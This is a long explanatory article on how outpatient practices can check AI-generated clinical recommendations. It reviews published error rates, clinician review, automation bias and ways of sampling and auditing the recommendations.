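# Checking AI-generated clinical recommendations in outpatient practice: sampling, validation and clinician review

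## What does a practice check, and when can it check?

Outpatient care is medical care for people who do not stay in a hospital. It includes visits to a family doctor or a specialist's clinic, and the messages, test results and repeat prescriptions handled between visits. AI systems now take part in much of this work. *The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)* (Chauhan, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI professionally, more than double the share three years earlier. When asked what would make them comfortable adopting such tools, 88% named validation by a trusted entity. An independent practice usually has no such entity to call on, so its own clinicians do the checking.

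Most of these tools run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on a large amount of text and produces text in response to instructions. An AI recommendation is a suggestion from such a system about one patient, such as a possible diagnosis, which test to order, or whether to continue a drug.

### Four kinds of recommendation, and one near relation

Some recommendations arrive as alerts during a visit. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, runs a tool called AI Consult inside its electronic medical record. When a clinician leaves a field such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to an LLM. It then shows a green mark if there is no concern, a yellow mark if there is advice the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must view before continuing. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based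 Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe a case in which a red alert led the clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

Other tools propose a diagnosis and a plan. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) asked 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice to describe their complaint to AMIE, a Google chatbot, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and offered the patient possible diagnoses, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a management plan, which the researchers kept for comparison and did not show to the patient or the clinician.

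Drafted replies to patients also carry medical advice, although they look more clerical. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* gives an example from a Dutch-speaking clinic. A patient with a recent norovirus infection was due to send in a stool sample, and the draft advised waiting until the virus had cleared, up to three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician's reply set the interval at four weeks, named the test (calprotectin, a marker of inflammation in the bowel) and explained what might follow if the value was high. The draft reads well on its own, and its faults show only when it is compared with the clinician's better reply.

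A pilot of AI prescription renewals in Utah covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including high blood pressure, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system, from the company Doctronic, looks for new warning signs, drug interactions and contraindications (reasons why this patient should not take this drug). If the case passes, the order goes to a pharmacy, and if something looks unusual or uncertain, the case goes to a clinician, which is called an escalation (Medical Economics, 2026). The design matters because an alert or a draft does nothing until a clinician acts on it, whereas a renewal can lead to a drug being dispensed with no further human step, although Utah began by requiring a physician to approve every renewal.

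AI "scribe" programs listen to the conversation during a visit and write the note. Some also suggest diagnoses or treatments, as Angus, Khera and colleagues point out in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, and those suggestions are recommendations like any other tool's. A note that only records the visit doesn't advise anything, but it can still affect later recommendations. If it leaves out the patient's remark about dizziness, the next tool to use the chart will make its recommendation without that information. Someone checking a recommendation therefore sometimes has to look at the original result or ask the patient, rather than rely on the note.

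### What counts as an error

Suppose a woman of 62 has taken lisinopril for her blood pressure for years. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium, especially when the kidneys are weakening, and too much potassium can disturb heart rhythm. Ten days ago a hospital laboratory found that her potassium was high and her kidney function had dropped. Her practice received the result as a scanned letter. The renewal system reads the medication list and the table of laboratory values, but not scans. She feels well, reports no side effects and takes no interacting drug. The system recommends renewing the prescription for another 90 days.

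*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), a safety benchmark built from physicians' real requests for specialist advice, distinguishes two kinds of error, and the lisinopril renewal contains both. An error of commission is recommending an inappropriate action, here the unchanged renewal, and an error of omission is leaving out an appropriate one, here a repeat blood test and a phone call. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the screen is wrong, yet they made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues counted. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

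To call a recommendation an error, a checker also needs a reference standard, which is the judgement or outcome used to mark it right or wrong. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) gives biopsies, laboratory tests and expert panels as examples. Brodeur and colleagues used the final diagnosis in the patient's chart eight weeks after the visit. The choice of standard can determine whether a recommendation counts as an error. If the standard in the lisinopril case is whether her usual doctor would have renewed the prescription, and that doctor had not seen the scanned letter either, the unsafe renewal would be marked right.

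### Four points at which to check

**Testing before adoption** starts with published evidence and written test cases. Before launch, Penda's clinical and IT staff also tried to make AI Consult fail. A test case with a high potassium value in the laboratory table would show whether the renewal system applies its potassium rule. The system would probably pass, but the test would not show how it handles scanned letters.

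A silent trial comes closer. The tool runs on live patient data in the clinic where it will be used, but its outputs are hidden from clinicians and don't affect care. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. There is still no formal guidance on how to conduct one, as *Clinical AI Beyond Development* also notes. A silent trial on the practice's own charts could expose the lisinopril problem, but only if a similar patient turns up during the trial and the person marking the results opens the letter. It cannot show how clinicians will behave once they see the output.

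**Live supervision** means that a clinician watches the system at work and can step in. In the AMIE study, a physician followed every chat over a shared screen and could stop it on four grounds: a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the exchange, potential clinical harm, or the patient's own request. No chat had to be stopped. Afterwards, the supervisor stayed on the call to correct any errors with the patient. This method protects strongly against problems that show in the conversation, but the lack of stops is evidence only about the conversation, and the researchers needed the chart review to judge the diagnoses. The woman on lisinopril would give calm, truthful answers, so the supervisor would have no grounds to stop the chat. If she happened to mention a recent hospital blood test, an alert supervisor might ask about it. The method also occupies a physician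 for the whole of every chat, which is more practical in a study than in a busy clinic.

**Review before release** means a clinician approves, edits or rejects the recommendation before it reaches the patient. For the lisinopril renewal, this is the best chance to catch the problem, since a reviewer who opens the incoming letters can stop the order before it is sent. A reviewer who reads only the system's summary, which reports no side effects or interactions, will miss what the system missed. Even the full chart may not help a reviewer with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, including when contradictory information is visible.

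**Retrospective audit** reviews all recommendations, or a sample of them (a spot check), after people have acted on them. Penda spot-checked an early version of AI Consult on 100 random cases. Reviewers scored the output from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). They gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not judge one because it had too little documentation. Unlike anyone who checked earlier, an auditor can see what happened next. A month later, the woman's chart may show an emergency visit for an irregular heartbeat. She has been taking the tablets all that time, so the audit is too late for her. It may still protect others, because a practice that finds one missed scan can search for every other renewal where the relevant result was scanned. A spot check can catch the error only if her case is in the sample.

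### Checking the tool and checking its user

For each case in that audit, Penda's reviewers had the notes from before the clinician used AI Consult, the tool's response and the final notes. With all three, a reviewer can judge separately whether the advice was good and whether the clinician handled it well, and the two judgments can differ sharply.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a randomised trial of a later version of AI Consult, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had experts judge 1,000 red alerts in this way. The experts rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed it in fewer than one case in five, and the experts considered the clinician's decision to follow it or not justified in only 28%. If reviewers had audited only the final prescriptions, they could have blamed the tool for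 poor care that came from ignoring its advice. Auditing the advice alone would have given the clinic a good rating and missed most of the problems.

The reverse also happens, when a careful clinician corrects bad advice so reliably that the tool looks safe until that clinician is away. A review of red alerts also cannot reveal visits where the tool showed green but should have raised an alert, so somebody has to examine visits without alerts too.

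### Why the vendor's testing does not settle the matter

Even if a vendor has tested its product honestly and well, the result may not hold in a particular clinic, partly because the clinic's patients may differ from those in the test. Chauhan imagines a tool built in a hospital where 20% of patients deteriorate, then moved to a primary care practice where 4% do. If the tool catches 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and wrongly flags 20% of those who will not in both settings, it raises 320 alerts among 1,000 hospital patients, and half are right. Among 1,000 primary care patients, it raises 224 alerts, of which only 32, or one in seven, are right, so clinicians there will soon learn to ignore it.

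Records also differ between practices. The lisinopril error comes from the way one practice files its letters, and no vendor's test set is likely to contain that. Wording alone can matter. When Wu and colleagues changed the details of their cases without changing the correct recommendation, every model did worse. Penda found other faults only by trying AI Consult in its own workflow. Early versions showed red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that Penda's clinicians could not realistically fill, and acknowledging one alert could set off another.

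The product can also change after a practice has tested it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists the usual causes: the company behind the model releases a new version, somebody adjusts the standing instructions, or the reference documents are replaced. A tool tested in October may therefore behave differently by June, even if nobody at the practice has touched it. Chauhan advises practices to get a contract that provides advance notice of changes, fresh validation data, and the right to stay on a fixed version in the meantime. Agweyu and colleagues treat their own results as a benchmark for one point in time, tied to the May 2025 release of the model GPT-4o.

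Regulators fill only part of the gap. US law exempts some decision-support software from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and FDA clearance does not necessarily require proof that patients do better. Local validation is hard even for large institutions. Angus and colleagues quote Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, who did not believe that any health system in the country could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. A small practice certainly won't manage that kind of validation, but it can do a narrower check of whether the recommendations its own patients receive are sound.

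### Time against rare errors

The obvious way to find out is to review everything, but that takes time. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. A renewal should take less, but at that pace 100 items would take seven and a half hours. Reviewing everything may not even improve safety. In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages missed two thirds of the erroneous ones on average.

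Sampling saves most of that time but misses most of the rare errors. Penda's reviewers found no unsafe output in the 99 cases they could judge, which suggests that unsafe output is not common. But if a tool made a serious error (one that could plausibly cause significant harm if followed) in one of every 200 cases on average, a random sample of 99 cases would include no serious errors about 60% of the time. At 1,000 recommendations a day, the same tool would make about five serious errors daily.

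## How often are AI recommendations in outpatient care wrong?

The rate of one serious error in 200 was an assumption that kept the arithmetic simple. Measured rates are harder to obtain because qualified people have to read and judge hundreds of real cases. Much of the best evidence comes from three studies of AI Consult at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya.

### Patient outcomes in the Penda trial

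Agweyu and colleagues ran their randomised trial in 16 clinics from April to July 2025. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Two family physicians independently judged each reported event.

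Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were about 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect, so the trial could not establish a benefit. The raw failure rate was higher in the AI group even though the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. If a clinic like that has a higher failure rate than average for reasons unrelated to the tool, it raises the AI group's overall rate.

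The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily miss a smaller effect. Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool, which is reassuring. But the researchers warn that this does not prove equal safety, because detecting a modest difference in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

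Outcomes are also a poor way to count bad recommendations, so somebody has to read the advice to find the error rate. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, trial co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care conditions clear up on their own. Better reasoning may therefore barely change outcomes, and the same presumably goes for worse reasoning. For example, a child with a cold who gets a needless antibiotic will usually be well in two weeks.

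### What experts made of the red alerts

The trial's panel of six family physicians rated 1,000 outputs tied to red alerts. They approved about 92%, rating 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% mostly so. They rated another 4.0% neutral, 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% unsafe and inappropriate.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 decisions unjustified, and bad advice explains few of them. The panel rated only 82 outputs neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned advice that it considered safe and appropriate.

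The large middle group is hard to interpret because Agweyu and colleagues name the panel in their published methods but do not define partial adherence. Suppose a red alert advises a clinician to stop an antibiotic and record the patient's temperature. A clinician who stops the antibiotic but does not record the temperature has partly followed the advice, and so has one who records the temperature but prescribes the antibiotic anyway. Only the second has left the important problem in place. The panel must have judged at least 289 of the partial responses unjustified, because full acceptances and refusals together could account for at most 427 of the 716 unjustified responses. A practice that repeats this exercise should record which parts of the advice the clinician followed and whether the omitted part mattered.

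### Errors behind a green mark

The 2025 quality-improvement study by Korom and colleagues covered visits of every colour, so it can show problems that the tool missed, which red alerts alone cannot. It included 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics, and the tool again ran on GPT-4o. About half of the 106 clinicians had access to AI Consult. For the others, the software ran hidden from them, so the researchers could see which colour each visit would have received. They gave a random sample of 5,666 visits to 108 physicians, who rated the notes without knowing about the tool.

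Clinicians with access to the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. When the tool's last mark for diagnosis was green, the physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits, and when its last mark for treatment was green, they found a treatment error in 33.6%. The corresponding rates for red marks were 46.2% and 68.1%, so the colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment. They were practically uninformative about the choice of tests, where the error rate was 29% after a red mark, 33% after a yellow one and 31% after a green one.

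The physicians counted any clinically meaningful fault in the visit, and treatment faults could include missing patient education or a missing follow-up plan, so these percentages don't measure the rate of dangerous omissions. The physicians also disagreed a lot. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

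The published reductions imply that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits and treatment errors in about 57%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* argues that these high starting rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the improvement. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, also paid for the study and took part in the analysis. But even if the physicians were twice as strict as they should have been, one green visit in ten would still contain a diagnostic error.

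### A random sample of the advice itself

The most direct estimate of AI Consult's own error rate comes from its first version, which also ran on GPT-4o and which clinicians opened by pressing a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled uses of this version from July to September 2024, balancing the sample by age. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 cases and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). They classed 37 of these (2.5% of all cases) as major safety concerns and 78 (5.3%) as minor.

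The most common fault was an inappropriate drug, in 54 cases, followed by the omission of a critical possible diagnosis, in 37. Some were mistakes a local clinician would not make. The model interpreted "FGC", shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The panel judged 99% of the responses consistent with local guidelines, so a practice that checks only for agreement with guidelines would miss most of the harmful ones.

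These reviewers attributed a change to the AI only if it matched something specific in the advice and departed from the clinician's first notes. By that test, harmful advice reached the final notes, fully or in part, in 67 of the 115 cases. Follow-up reviews found no patient who was harmed as a result.

The figure of 2.5% for major concerns is less certain than it looks. One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 cases. When the researchers reviewed the major cases again, many turned out to be judgement calls, and in most of them the model had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes or left something out, rather than proposing a new harmful action. Counting endorsed mistakes as errors seems fair for a tool meant to give a second opinion, though whether the software is to blame for them is debatable.

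Penda's own staff had earlier audited the same version and found nothing unsafe in the 99 cases they could judge. If 7.8% of recommendations were harmful, a random sample of 99 would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing none, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. If only the major concerns count, that chance rises to about 8%, so luck remains a possible explanation. Penda may have adjusted the tool between the two reviews, but more likely the two sets of reviewers used different thresholds for harm.

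### The physicians' own error rate

A rate of 2.5% or 7.8% is best compared with the risk patients face without AI. In the same sample, the panel found a severe or life-threatening risk in 9% of the clinicians' first notes, written before they consulted the tool. This suggests that the clinicians' unaided work contained more danger than the advice did, although the comparison is rough because the reviewers graded notes and advice on different scales.

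*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, by Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025), reports a fuller comparison from a virtual urgent care service run with Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles medical centre. Patients answered about 25 questions in a chat, and the software then suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. Physicians could see these suggestions by scrolling down before or during the video visit, but nobody recorded whether they did.

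The software, from the company K Health, combined written rules based on guidelines with machine-learning models trained on medical records to choose among known options. It was not an LLM.

Reviewers rated the software's initial recommendations and the physicians' final decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. They rated 77.1% of the AI recommendations and 67.1% of the physicians' decisions optimal. They rated 2.8% of the AI recommendations (confidence interval 1.4% to 5.2%) and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions (2.9% to 7.3%) potentially harmful. These intervals overlap, so it is unclear which was safer. Potentially harmful examples included failing to send a patient with COVID-19, fatigue and shortness of breath to an emergency department, and prescribing a drug despite a known allergy.

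Reviewers also rated both the AI recommendation and the physician's decision potentially harmful in 1.8% of visits, which accounted for nearly two thirds of all the potentially harmful AI recommendations. A practice that uses the physician's decision as its reference standard could mark some of these recommendations as correct, as in the lisinopril case.

The researchers' selection of visits favoured the software. They started with 1,023 visits over about a month in 2024 and kept the 733 with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, for which earlier work had shown the software to be accurate. Removing incomplete records left 639. They then excluded 133 of these, about one in five, in which the software had withheld its recommendations because its confidence was low. Removing visits handled by non-physicians left 461.

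Withholding uncertain advice is good design, but it makes the software look more accurate than it would if it had to answer every time. If, for example, 10% of the withheld recommendations were harmful, including them would raise the overall rate of harmful recommendations from 2.8% to about 4.3%. A practice whose tool always gives an answer should therefore not use the 2.8% figure.

The ratings also have weaknesses. The reviewers could tell which recommendations came from the software, K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the review. More than half of the visits where the AI and the physician differed needed a third reviewer.

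Still, comparing the tool with clinicians is the right design. A tool with a 3% rate of serious errors is better than clinicians who make such errors 5% of the time on the same task, but worse than clinicians who make them 1% of the time. A practice can find out how its own clinicians compare only by having the same reviewers grade some of their unassisted decisions on the same scale, preferably without knowing which decisions came from the tool.

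### Judges who have met the patient

All the figures so far are based on written records or transcripts, and a reviewer reading a note cannot know about symptoms that nobody recorded.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided that limitation at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. The model was the September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the AEA RCT Registry. A physician then examined and treated the same patient independently, and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which came after the feedback. An error in assigning the order of the plans limited these ratings to 491 patients. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

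University-based doctors who read a subset of the notes preferred the plans written with AI help, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model gave an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and its suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. They did not detect significantly more disease.

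A disagreement with a physician is not necessarily an error, let alone a serious one, so the study does not provide a rate comparable to 2.5% or 2.8%. It does suggest that note review can make an AI tool look better than it is, because the reviewer and the model rely on the same incomplete note. Better notes would help only a little. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its feedback improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

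### A rate to plan for

Three of the studies give a rate for faulty advice, each with a narrow and a broad definition of harm.

| Study | System | Advice reviewed | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues, randomised trial | GPT-4o, May 2025 release | 1,000 red-alert outputs | 1.1% unsafe and inappropriate | 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate |
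| Agweyu and colleagues, safety review | GPT-4o, in use in 2024 | 1,469 uses, sampled at random | 2.5% major concern | 7.8% any potential harm |
| Zeltzer and colleagues | K Health software, not an LLM | 461 selected visits | 2.8% potentially harmful | 13.9% inadequate or potentially harmful |

For general advice on diagnosis and treatment, a practice could plan for serious errors in 1% to 3% of recommendations, a judgement based on three imperfect studies. A practice with 200 recommendations a week would then expect two to six serious errors a week. Sampling error alone widens the range to roughly 0.5% to 5%, and a careful practice would test its plans against those limits too. A small spot check will probably find no serious errors if the rate is near 0.5%, while a rate near 5% would put many patients at risk before the practice had finished measuring it.

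That range describes the software's advice before clinicians act on it. *From model failure to system harm* argues from the two Agweyu studies that how much of the advice clinicians adopt and what happens to patients need to be measured separately.

The error rate in a given practice depends heavily on the task, so a single average for "medical AI" would mean little. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a systematic review, cites inadequate advice on controlling the source of an infection in 9% of cases, potentially hazardous plans for bloodstream infections in 16%, and wrong isolation precautions for sepsis in 71%. These rates do not apply to a family practice, because they mostly concern hospital problems and different teams set the standards. None of the field studies in the table measured prescription renewals or drafted messages separately, so 1% to 3% is only a starting guess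 for those tasks.

The severity threshold can affect the error rate even more. For the trial's 1,000 red-alert outputs, the same reviewers' ratings give an error rate of 1.1% if only "unsafe and inappropriate" counts as an error, and 50.6% if anything short of "definitely safe and appropriate" counts. Buyers therefore need to know how a vendor defines an error to interpret its advertised error rate.

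Newer models should do better on some of this. GPT-4o and o1-mini date from 2024, and a product bought in late 2026 may well run on a much stronger model. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to be better at reasoning and filtering unsafe output. A stronger model is less likely to misjudge a drug, but it still cannot use a laboratory result it never receives. A practice can hope for a rate below 1%, but it should measure the rate before relying on it.

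Finally, the patients in these studies may be very different from a practice's own. If a tool makes serious errors in 1% of simple cases and 5% of complicated ones, its overall error rate is 1.8% in a clinic where a fifth of the cases are complicated and 3.4% where three fifths are. Richard Riley, who also co-authored the trial, told the University of Birmingham that researchers still need to evaluate whether the findings hold in higher-income settings.

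Older patients are the most obvious gap in the evidence. Only 1.5% of the patients in the Penda trial were over 55. The 2024 sample included 14 people aged 60 or older, and the reviewers found no harmful advice for any of them. Even if the true rate of harmful advice in that group were 10%, a sample of 14 would include none almost a quarter of the time. The 62-year-old woman on lisinopril is in this age group, as are many patients who take several long-term drugs.

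## Do clinicians catch the errors when they review every recommendation?

When a tool makes serious errors in 1% to 3% of its recommendations, the usual safeguard is to have a clinician sign off on every recommendation. How well this works depends on the reviewer's sensitivity, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer identifies as wrong. Suppose a tool makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 recommendations and a clinician reviews all 1,000. A clinician with 95% sensitivity would miss one error, while a clinician with 30% sensitivity would miss 14.

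### Faulty drafts in the inbox

In a simulation study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages each, with an AI-written draft reply to every message. The physicians could edit a draft or send it as it was. Four of the drafts contained errors. Only one physician corrected all four, according to the PcMED Project. The clinical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error.

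That leaves five to seven of the 20 physicians who caught any given error, a reviewer sensitivity of 25% to 35%. The estimate is rough because the group was small. If 5 of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate among similar physicians could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The one physician who caught all four errors may also have been lucky. If every physician had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, the chance that at least one in a group of 20 would catch all four would be about one in five.

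The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without editing them. Since they missed about two thirds of the errors, they must have edited roughly another quarter of the faulty drafts without correcting the error.

In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. A practice that asks its clinicians whether they trust a tool will therefore learn little about whether they are catching its mistakes.

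### Physicians with training in AI

All 20 physicians in the simulation worked from drafts, so the simulation cannot show how they would have done without the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with a comparison group. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

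Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and choose whether to open diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which advice each participant had received, scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

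The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

These averages understate the effect of the bad advice, because half of the cases in the affected group came with good advice. If the physicians did as well as the comparison group on those cases, their first choice was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors. If the other 30% were as accurate as the comparison group, the physicians who looked at the flawed advice chose the right diagnosis about half the time.

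Half is better than the result for patient messages, possibly because the reviewers had twelve minutes per case and reference works at hand. Most physicians can spend far less time on a routine message.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians reliable reviewers, but the training may still have helped. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, that every participant had taken the course, so nobody knows how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

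### Mistakes the physicians would have made anyway

A physician who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. To tell whether the recommendation led to the mistake, researchers have to record what the software would have advised in cases where physicians couldn't see its advice.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied 13 Spanish family physicians who interviewed simulated patients by voice in 260 consultations, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 consultations, the physicians saw diagnostic suggestions from an assistant built on GPT-4o. In the other 120, the assistant ran but its suggestions were hidden from them. The assistant made many errors on its own, so the researchers did not plant any.

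The counts below show how often the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestion.

| Assistant's suggestion | Physician could see it | Physician could not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Even without seeing the suggestion, physicians arrived at the assistant's wrong answer in 40% of the cases where it was wrong, so some cases produce the same error in physicians and software. When physicians saw the suggestion, the figure was 57%. Automation bias can account only for this increase, which was not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

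Seeing the suggestion raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when the assistant was right and by about 17 points when it was wrong. If those figures are roughly accurate, the physicians moved towards the assistant's suggestion almost regardless of whether it was right. They still benefited overall, because the assistant was right more often than wrong. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it.

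In the easiest quarter of cases, though, physicians did about 8 points worse with the assistant. This was an exploratory analysis, and at least one author is affiliated with the vendor, Medsys AI. The result still deserves attention because an ordinary clinic sees many more easy cases than this study included.

Sánchez describes a starker example, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, believing that a new AI product was suggesting the category for each. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. The experimenters had made the first ten suggestions correct to win the readers' trust. A fairly good tool also wins trust in ordinary use, because most of its suggestions are correct.

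In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled physicians about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI system. Clinicians therefore do not seem especially prone to accepting errors from AI.

The absence of a warning can mislead people too. In a study of cancers that an AI system had failed to mark, ten British breast-screening readers had a median sensitivity of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and used an unusual mix of images, but it is relevant to outpatient tools because most of their severe errors are omissions. A green mark or a renewal summary that lists no problems may make a clinician less likely to look for any.

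Reviewers also defer more when a recommendation is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The lisinopril renewal is hard to verify because the clinician has to find and open a scanned hospital letter to check it, while agreeing takes one click.

### Good advice that clinicians reject

So far the failure has been accepting bad advice. Clinicians also reject or overlook good advice, and patients pay for that as well.

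In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why physicians using GPT-4 scored so much lower than GPT-4 alone, but they suggest that possible reasons include poor prompts and a tendency to dismiss correct suggestions that contradicted a first impression.

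Clinicians at Penda's clinics also left much of the sound advice in red alerts unused. In the Spanish simulation, the physicians' first diagnosis differed from a correct suggestion on the screen in 16 of 89 consultations.

A practice has to count wrong recommendations accepted and good ones rejected separately, because an override rate (the share of recommendations that clinicians reject or substantially change) mixes the two. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, a clinician who rejects exactly those 10 has an override rate of 10%, and so does one who accepts all 10 and rejects 10 good ones. The first clinician's patients receive 100 sound decisions, but the second's receive between 80 and 90, depending on how many of the rejected good recommendations are replaced with sound decisions. Telling the second clinician to be more sceptical might not help, because they could simply reject more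 good advice.

### When the draft is better than the reviewer

Rejecting good advice becomes a bigger problem as the tools improve. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested physician review before the patient receives a message. They used g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE that is not allowed to give patients individual medical advice. It interviews the patient by text, then writes a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads the note and draft alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

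Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Each case also went to an early-career primary care physician and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who worked under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know who had written the drafts. Independent physicians then rated both the original and the edited notes.

The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message to the patient, edited or unedited, in 93.3% of cases. Their edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in four of 60 cases, left it about the same in 43 and made it worse in 13 (21.7%). When one of the early-career physicians wrote the draft, the same kind of review improved the diagnosis in 12 of 60 cases.

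This pattern probably arose partly because g-AMIE's drafts had less to fix. Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Edits can also worsen an unusually good draft more than they can improve it, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the pattern.

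The ratings may also undervalue the reviewers' work. Many of their edits shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by cutting the reasoning behind the list of diagnoses, and a rater could mark down the shorter version even though a busy colleague would prefer it. The reviewers also consistently corrected details that the AI had made up or recalled incorrectly, which a score for diagnostic quality may not reflect. Edits tended to improve the follow-up arrangements but worsen the choice of tests. However, the independent raters judged that the reviewers had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

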